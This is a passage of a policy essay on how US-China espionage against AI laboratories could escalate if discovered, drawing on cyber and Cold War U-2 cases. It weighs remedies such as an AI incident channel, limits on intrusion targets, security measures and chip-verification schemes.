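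This reasoning should apply even more strongly to ordinary espionage, which destroys nothing and which most victims also practise. It is less convincing for an AI laboratory whose government thinks the next model will decide the balance of power. Borghard and Lonergan make an exception for cases where the stakes are high and a state wants to escalate but has no cyberattack ready. They think this is the main danger, because the state might then turn to physical force.

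### What could change in a crisis

Buchanan and Cunningham describe how discovering an intruder could become dangerous. An intruder who broke into a network months or years earlier may still be there when a crisis begins for an unrelated reason, such as a collision between two military aircraft. Both sides expect trouble, so they search their networks more thoroughly and find intruders they had missed.

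Searching harder for intrusions during a crisis can make a rival look more aggressive. Suppose a rival has had footholds in 20 networks for years, and the defenders usually find one a month. During a crisis they search everywhere and find eight in a week. Ministers who hear this may conclude that the rival is preparing to attack, although it has done nothing new. Evidence that the footholds are old counts against a sudden change of plan, but it doesn't prove that the rival was only spying, since a saboteur also has to break in early.

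The rival can't easily clear this up, because it may not want to admit that it broke in, and the victim has little reason to believe a claim that it was only reading files. Buchanan and Cunningham found that American policy recognised that a victim could mistake espionage for preparation for an attack. Chinese writers recognised that the two are hard to tell apart, but did not discuss how this could lead to escalation. At the time, the two countries also had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents.

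The evidence for this argument is mostly official statements, doctrine and organisation charts, which show what governments have considered but not what a frightened leader would do. Buchanan and Cunningham call their findings tentative and accept that the same material could support the opposite conclusion. They claim only that nobody can dismiss the risk, and such a modest claim is hard to dispute.

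James Acton, a specialist in nuclear policy, worries about systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The United States, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and conventional missiles. An intruder seeking information about a conventional war could end up in a network that its owner needs for nuclear deterrence. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton describes three ways a state might wrongly conclude that its nuclear forces were under attack. It could mistake espionage for an attack, find malicious software that had spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one, or blame its opponent for a third party's operation. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons might feel pressure to use them first.

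The risk of escalation also depends on how a network is built. Schneider (2026) argues that a highly centralised command network can tempt a rival into deliberate nuclear escalation, because disabling a few points could do so much damage. Complicated networks that mix nuclear and conventional functions make inadvertent escalation more likely. AI may pose a similar risk. If a laboratory also runs models for the armed forces, an attempt to steal its trade secrets could look like an attack on the military.

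Scholars who expect restraint and those who warn of danger disagree less than they seem to. Jervis and Jason Healey argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that hacking can relieve pressure between rivals in calm times and add to it in a crisis. If so, a government can't count on the long record of restraint to hold in a crisis.

### Spying that states absorbed, and spying that they did not

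In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the background-check records of about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. The files contained details that a foreign intelligence service could use to identify American spies or blackmail officials. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect but said he had to "salute" the Chinese for what they had done, and that the United States would have taken the same opportunity. According to Valeriano and Jensen, the United States responded to Chinese hacking in this period with both covert retaliation and negotiations. The two countries' presidents reached an agreement on commercial hacking that September.

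The SolarWinds operation was easier to mistake for an attack. Russian foreign intelligence hid malicious code in an update to network-management software, and about 18,000 customers installed it before the security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020. The hackers then explored far fewer networks, including those of nine federal agencies. They could have tried to damage those networks with the same access, and Senator Dick Durbin called the operation "virtually a declaration of war". But investigators found evidence of spying, not destruction. In April 2021 President Biden expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions, and Russia expelled ten Americans. The two presidents held a summit in June.

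An exposed spy plane did much more damage to diplomacy in 1960. American U-2s had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956. The Soviets tracked them on radar but had no weapon that could reach them, and kept their complaints private. On 1 May 1960, two weeks before a summit in Paris, a Soviet missile brought one down. The United States said it was a weather plane that had strayed off course. Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, alive. President Eisenhower accepted responsibility but refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed.

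The case is unusually useful because the Soviet government had known about the same kind of spying for almost four years, so it learned little new about American intentions on 1 May. But it could now shoot the planes down, and the flights had become public, which made them harder for Khrushchev to ignore. He also had little hope of getting what he wanted on Berlin, which may have been another reason to abandon the summit. Even so, neither side used the incident as a reason to go to war.

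In October 1962, U-2 flights came much closer to causing a war. Photographs from one of them revealed Soviet missiles in Cuba. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) reports that on 24 October the United States raised its military alert to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest level, for the only time in its history. Three days later, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow, killing its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb a missile site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait.

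On the same day, Charles Maultsby, a U-2 pilot collecting air samples near the North Pole, got lost and strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles went up to protect him. Maultsby got home, and the next day Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. This is the closest historical parallel to the fear that a victim will mistake spying for an attack.

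| Case | Timing | Target | Publicity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, 2015 | No military crisis | Personnel records | High, but officials treated it as normal spying | Covert retaliation and talks |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | No military crisis | Government and company networks | High | Expulsions and sanctions |
| U-2 over the Soviet Union, 1960 | Two weeks before a summit | Military sites | Very high, after a false cover story | Summit collapsed |
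| U-2s over Cuba and Siberia, 1962 | Height of a nuclear crisis | Missile sites in Cuba, none in Siberia | Cuban shoot-down public within hours | Danger of war, then a settlement |

Timing explains more of the differences than any other factor. A stray plane over Siberia would have been a diplomatic nuisance in an ordinary week, but in October 1962 it could have looked like the start of a nuclear attack.

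The target of the spying matters because it limits what the victim can reasonably fear. Stolen personnel files can ruin careers and expose spies, but they can't stop a country from defending itself. Stealing emails from an AI lab's policy staff is closer to stealing personnel files, while breaking into its training systems is more like flying over missile sites, at least if the government sees the model as a strategic weapon.

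Eisenhower's false story left him little room to retreat, but publicity also makes an intrusion harder to ignore. In early 2023, people in Montana saw and photographed a Chinese balloon that was crossing the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken then postponed a visit to Beijing, and an American fighter shot the balloon down. The Pentagon later said that Chinese balloons had crossed American territory several times before, but those crossings had caused no public dispute. An AI company might find it hard to keep a serious break-in quiet, because it has investors and customers to inform and employees who may talk to journalists.

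Existing channels helped Kennedy and Khrushchev settle the Cuban missile crisis. On the evening of 27 October 1962, the president's brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day. In 1960, the American and Soviet leaders had already travelled to Paris to meet each other, but being able to talk wasn't enough. In 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the balloon was shot down. A channel helps only if both governments want to use it, and they may be too angry to do so once spying is discovered.

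No one can weigh these conditions precisely with so few cases. Historians remember the two U-2 episodes because they went badly, while many discoveries that didn't lead to escalation remain secret. Shooting down a spy plane can also kill its pilot, and Anderson's death raised the pressure on Kennedy in a way that deleting a hacker's account wouldn't have.

### Prosecutions, secrecy and the demand for more spying

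Theft and spying connected with AI have so far led to much milder responses. The United States prosecuted Linwei Ding and sanctioned five Chinese companies, and China threatened unspecified countermeasures. American agencies have publicly accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Neither government is publicly known to have attacked the other's AI laboratories in return. Borghard and Lonergan note that the United States also answered earlier Chinese theft mostly with diplomacy and legal measures.

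Companies have also tightened their own rules. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see or discuss its new algorithms and was keeping some of its technology on computers cut off from the internet. OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after DeepSeek, which it suspected of distillation, released its model that January. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership, citing legal and security risks.

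These measures probably reduce what the other country can learn openly. An engineer who can't discuss an algorithm with colleagues won't discuss it with a Chinese researcher at a conference. A customer who loses access to a model can no longer test it without deception. Each government then has more reason to spy, and if its rival discovers the spying, companies may tighten these measures further.

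Spying is only one cause of this secrecy. American laboratories keep secrets from each other because they are competitors, and would even if China didn't exist. Washington limits chip sales mainly to slow Chinese AI and its military uses. Beijing restricts foreign travel by leading researchers partly because it fears they will reveal too much or not come back. Exposed theft gives officials and companies another argument for restrictions many of them already wanted.

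The Chinese and US governments would spy on AI developers even if the companies published more, so the claim that less access produces more spying also needs qualification. China stole American industrial secrets on a large scale in the 2000s, when students, engineers and investors moved between the countries much more freely. The NSA broke into Huawei during the same broad period of openness. The US government asked for more intelligence on foreign AI in 2025, shortly after DeepSeek had surprised officials with a model anyone could download.

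Secrecy may have a larger effect on what spies look for. When a laboratory publishes its methods, a foreign government can use its spies to investigate something else. If the laboratory stops publishing, the government needs a human source or a hacker to learn the same facts. Intrusions could then increase even if the government is no more curious than before, and some would reach parts of a laboratory where a spy is hard to distinguish from a saboteur.

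Whether this cycle grows depends on how many new attempts each exposed intrusion provokes and what share of them is discovered. Healey and Jervis call a system stable if a disturbance triggers forces that counteract it, and unstable if the disturbance leads to a bigger one. Suppose each exposed intrusion leads the rivals to make three new attempts between them, and they discover 20% of all attempts. Each exposure then leads to 0.6 more on average, so the effect shrinks with each round, for a total of about 2.5 exposures including the first. If better monitoring raises the share they discover to 40%, each exposure leads to 1.2 more on average and the cycle grows.

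Better monitoring could therefore make relations worse even as it makes laboratories safer. But the example holds the number of new attempts per exposure fixed, and stronger defences should also discourage some attempts. If the laboratories still discover 40% of attempts but each exposure leads to only two new ones, the average falls to 0.8 further exposures per exposure, and the cycle dies out after about five exposures in total. Nobody has measured these numbers for AI espionage. The mild responses so far are compatible with either path, because when only a few cases are public, a slowly growing cycle looks much like one that is dying out.

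## Agreements and practices that could limit the danger

The United States and China are unlikely to stop spying on each other's AI developers, but they might be able to make the spying less alarming when it is discovered. They could tolerate some kinds of observation, put some targets off limits, talk during a crisis, or replace some spying with agreed checks. Governments have tried most of these ideas with missiles or ordinary hacking, with mixed results.

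### Observation that rivals tolerate

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. Moscow wouldn't accept foreign inspectors, so under Article XII each side checked the other with "national technical means of verification". The treaty didn't define the phrase, but both governments understood it to include spy satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or deliberately conceal things from them, though neither had to change its existing construction practices.

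Article XII formalized an existing tolerance of satellite spying. In 1962 the Soviet Union argued at the United Nations that spying from space was illegal, but it dropped the objection the following year, by which time it had its own photographic satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

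States could accept satellites partly because a satellite can't alter what it photographs, whereas an intruder in a laboratory's network often can alter the files there. Extending Article XII's protection to hackers would oblige a laboratory that found a Chinese intruder to leave them in place, without knowing whether they would start changing files, and to keep open an entry point that criminals might also use. No company would agree to that. A human source who only talks about a training schedule is less dangerous, but one with an engineer's account could tamper with the model, and states treat both kinds of source as criminals.

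That leaves satellite images of data centres, measurements of their heat and power supply, and the study of published models. The two countries can already do this without an agreement, but an agreement could add a ban on concealment, such as disguising a data centre as a warehouse. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further and let the United States ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of certain missile shelters so that satellites could see inside. A developer might similarly shut down an agreed share of its chips at an hour the rival chose, so that the rival could watch the building cool. This would help the rival estimate the site's computing power, but would not show what the developer used it for.

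### Limits on purpose and target

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. They did not rule out spying for national security. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before and was reportedly preparing sanctions.

Chinese commercial hacking did fall, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported a sharp drop in break-ins by 72 groups that it linked to China, which it attributed partly to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American exposure of the hackers. Some groups may also have become harder to detect. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the NSA said that China was by then well outside the agreement's bounds, and a month later American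 prosecutors charged two men with stealing from technology companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. The agreement probably reinforced the decline for two or three years, which was a useful but temporary benefit.

A rule that limits the purpose of espionage is especially hard to apply to theft from an AI laboratory. A government can steal a training plan to inform its defence ministry without breaking the 2015 understanding, but it breaks the understanding if it passes the plan to a domestic developer. The theft looks the same to the victim in both cases, and the victim may learn how the plan was used only when a competing product appears, if at all.

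Limits on targets are easier to check, because investigators can often see which systems an intruder entered. Also in 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, adopted voluntary norms. Under one, states should not knowingly support hacking that breaches their legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The General Assembly later called on all states to follow the norms.

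The critical infrastructure norm has two gaps. It covers damage, so China could argue that a foothold like Volt Typhoon's complies until someone uses it. It also lets each state decide which of its infrastructure is critical. A government could name the training systems of its leading laboratories, but its rival would not have to accept the list. A more useful rule for AI would bar any unauthorised entry into systems that can change a frontier model's data, code or weights. Both countries' intelligence services would dislike this rule because those systems hold much of the information they want.

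### Why the law leaves espionage open

No general treaty prohibits spying in peacetime. The Hague Regulations of 1907 cover the treatment of spies captured in war, and the Vienna Convention of 1961 protects embassy archives, but neither covers a company's servers. Customary international law doesn't prohibit it either. A customary rule exists only when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, and nearly all states spy while punishing foreign spies under their own criminal law. An American court can therefore convict a Chinese hacker without anyone establishing that China broke international law.

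The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by a group of legal experts, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage isn't unlawful in itself, although the method used may be. Governments disagree about which methods are unlawful. France holds that a foreign state's intrusion into French systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that he could find no separate sovereignty rule for cyberspace. Intervention in another state's affairs is unlawful only if it involves coercion, and reading files does not by itself coerce anyone.

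Corrupting a training run would be much easier to condemn than copying a schedule, because it does damage. But a legal distinction between the two doesn't help a victim that can't tell which is happening. The embassy rule at least shows that states can put certain places off limits to spies when they all have something to protect, even if they sometimes break the rule.

### A channel for AI incidents

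A crisis channel gives a government a way to say quickly that an intrusion was an accident, though it can't prevent one. The Chinese foreign ministry said that Trump and Xi had agreed in September to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. They also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House gave a similar account but used "SI" instead of "AI" and said the leaders had agreed on that wording. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

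The two governments emphasised different things afterwards. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman linked the dialogue to a central role for the United Nations. Bessent said it could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither mentioned spying on each other's laboratories.

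The two sides left much of the detail for talks in November. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a report reprinted from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes someone on the Chinese negotiating side who blamed a lack of time. Its list of open questions includes what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or an intrusion that uses AI would count. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff to run the channel.

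The channel was apparently still unfinished on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrased Bessent as saying that the two countries "are establishing" it. UDN reported that the governments had confirmed the next round for the 27th, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it took place. In early December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a Free Press Journal article relaying South China Morning Post reporting, called the status of both the dialogue and the channel unclear. Bessent and He Lifeng, who led the September talks, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting during the Shenzhen summit. Officials may have met quietly on the 27th, but governments usually announce a round that went well.

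Earlier crisis channels have a mixed record. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. American officials complained that Chinese officials did not answer the phone in the first hours, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for messages about cyber incidents. The United States reportedly used this channel in October 2016 to warn Russia about interference in the American election. The warning reached Moscow, but nobody outside the two governments knows whether it had any effect.

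A message is also more believable if it arrives before the victim finds the intruder. Suppose a victim thinks there is a 30% chance that an intrusion was an accident. If governments would volunteer a warning in 60% of real accidents and 2% of deliberate operations, an early warning should raise the victim's estimate to about 93%. After the intrusion is discovered, a guilty government also has a reason to claim it was an accident. If governments would make that claim in 90% of real accidents and 60% of deliberate operations, the claim should raise the estimate to only 39%. An early warning is possible only if the developer notices the intrusion before the victim does, and OpenAI took a week to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

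The channel would help much less with ordinary espionage, which a government is unlikely to admit to on a hotline.

### Restraint by the intruder

A government can also make its own spying less threatening without anyone else's agreement. It could order its hackers to stay out of systems that can change a training run, use read-only accounts, and carry no destructive tools. It could require a person's approval before an AI agent moves to a new system. During a crisis, when discovery is most dangerous, it could stop new intrusions.

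Some intruders have limited their operations in this way. Stuxnet's developers programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China were much less careful when they broke into Exchange email servers in early 2021. They left back doors on tens of thousands of machines, and other attackers could use some of those back doors. A spy who leaves a back door like that at an AI lab may let in a saboteur unconnected to the spy's government.

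The victim may not be able to verify any of this. If its records are intact, it can see what the intruder has done, but not what the intruder's orders are or whether they will change. An intruder who has an administrator's password and hasn't touched the training data may have chosen not to, or may not have done so yet. The spying government could publish its rules, but it would have to admit to the spying, and a government planning sabotage could publish the same rules.

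A laboratory can make it easier to see when a spy has refrained from tampering. If it separates permission to read files from permission to change them, and sends its activity records to a machine the intruder can't reach, its staff can show that a particular intruder never had the means to tamper. The laboratory's good security then also benefits a careful spy.

Restraint would also make a spy who did enter the training systems more alarming. Suppose again that an intruder is 90% likely to be a spy and 10% likely to be a saboteur, and that every saboteur enters the training systems. If half of all spies go there too, an intruder in those systems has about an 18% chance of being a saboteur. If orders reduce the share of spies who go there to 5%, the chance rises to about 69%. Most victims would find the intruder only in their email and could relax, but one hacker who ignored the rule could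 cause more alarm than before. A government that adopts the rule therefore needs to be sure that all its agencies and contractors follow it, which China and the United States might both find difficult.

### Security that blocks tampering but leaves something to see

One remedy is stronger security, which laboratories want anyway. It stops theft and tampering, including by criminals and terrorists whom both governments fear. There is a precedent for a state helping a rival with security. From 1991 the United States paid to secure nuclear weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union, because it worried more about who might steal them than about Moscow having them. But security good enough to keep out a rival state also stops that state from seeing what the laboratory is doing. It may then assume the worst, as in the dilemma *The Manhattan Trap* describes.

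The trade-off is less severe than it looks because something can be protected without being hidden. During the Cold War, both sides put missiles in hardened silos that were hard to destroy but easy to count by satellite. Submarines were harder to find at sea, but each side could count the other's as they were built. So each side could know roughly how many missiles the other had without being able to destroy them all.

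For an AI laboratory, this suggests putting the strictest controls on changes to data, code and weights, and on copying the weights. A rival that learned when the next training run would start could do little harm with that, unless it wanted to time an attack. A government that moved its laboratories towards RAND's highest security level could also tell its rival some of what the rival's spies had previously found out, such as the size of planned training runs and the results of certain safety tests.

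Sharing schedules voluntarily also has problems. Companies don't want competitors to know their plans, and a schedule they share might be false, so the rival would want a way to check it.

### Checks that answer one question

An inspector can sometimes confirm a fact without seeing the secret behind it. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts worked on instruments that would examine a sealed container of nuclear weapons material and show only whether the contents passed a test. They built prototypes, but the political problems proved harder than the technical ones, and their governments never used the instruments in real inspections.

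*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes similar checks for AI. Each advanced chip would have an identity number and be listed in a register, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Auditors could also send a cryptographic challenge, a small puzzle, to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

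Random challenges work well even when they cover few chips. If a developer secretly used 5% of its registered chips, challenging 100 chips would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one of them. If it used only 1%, 100 challenges would have a 63% chance and 300 would have a 95% chance. But challenges can't find chips that aren't on the register.

| Check | What the rival learns | How ready it is |
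|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and heat measurements | Where large data centres are and roughly how hard they run | In use now |
| Chip register and spot checks | Who holds the registered chips | Uses ordinary accounting methods, but the United States and China share no register |
| Random challenges to chips | Whether a chip is busy | A proposal that no rival states have tried |
| Rerunning samples of a training run | Whether the developer trained what it declared | At the research stage, partly because large runs rarely repeat exactly |
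| Joint tests of a finished model | Whether it has a particular dangerous ability | Companies and allied governments do this voluntarily, but rivals don't |

The harder technical problem is that the state under inspection owns the chips and can open them up. Some AI chips can already produce a signed statement of what software they are running. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that extracts the secret keys behind such statements from Intel and AMD processors, using physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment. They could also use the keys to undermine Nvidia's version of the check. A government could spend far more, so inspectors would still need to visit and look for signs of tampering, as Belfield also proposes. These methods therefore reduce intrusive inspections but don't eliminate them.

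Belfield would start with domestic rules, then have an international agency monitor them, and let only countries that complied import the best chips. He argues that this approach is more practical for AI than it was for nuclear technology, because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and says the plan depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous numbers of chips in one place.

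It also depends on China wanting foreign chips, and Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If they catch up, access to American chips will no longer be much of a reward, and a register would work only if China added its own chips to it.

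### Whether China would exploit an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also argue that China gains by slowing everyone else down because it is behind in the best models and chips. They call meaningful verification almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Instead of a treaty, they favor denying China chips and moving as fast as possible.

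An American company that hid a training run would have to worry about courts, journalists and its own staff, while a Chinese company working with its government would worry less. This difference in openness also means that the United States starts with less information about its rival, so it could gain more than China from checks that applied equally to both. Dodge and Hochberg say that arms control limited what the United States could learn about the weapons it covered. But the ABM Treaty protected American satellites, and the New START treaty of 2010 allowed up to 18 inspections a year in Russia.

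The Krasnoyarsk radar offers some support to both sides of this argument. The Soviet Union built it in violation of a treaty that served Soviet interests, but the United States found out because the radar was enormous. An undeclared training run on unregistered chips would be much harder to detect. Versailles is a stronger precedent for the objection, because other governments knew that Germany was cheating and did little about it, a problem that better verification wouldn't have fixed.

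The claim that verification is almost impossible is too strong. Inspectors can count chips and check whether they are running, though they can't inspect a model and see every use its owner will make of it. Dodge and Hochberg point to chip smuggling and to Chinese companies that rent American chips through cloud services, both of which would also undermine the export controls they recommend. If governments can track chips well enough to enforce those controls, they can probably use some of the same methods to verify an agreement.

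It is also unclear whether Beijing wants a slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry, according to The Free Press Journal. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. They were talking mainly about China's own industry, so their remarks don't rule out a plan to slow only the Americans. But a government preparing to trap its rival in a mutual slowdown would have reason to encourage its experts to praise the idea.

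A treaty limiting AI development is in any case "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP. The objection is much weaker against an incident channel or a promise not to touch training systems, because neither would slow an American laboratory. If China failed to report an accident that American intelligence had already detected, Washington would learn something about how far to trust Beijing before giving anything up.
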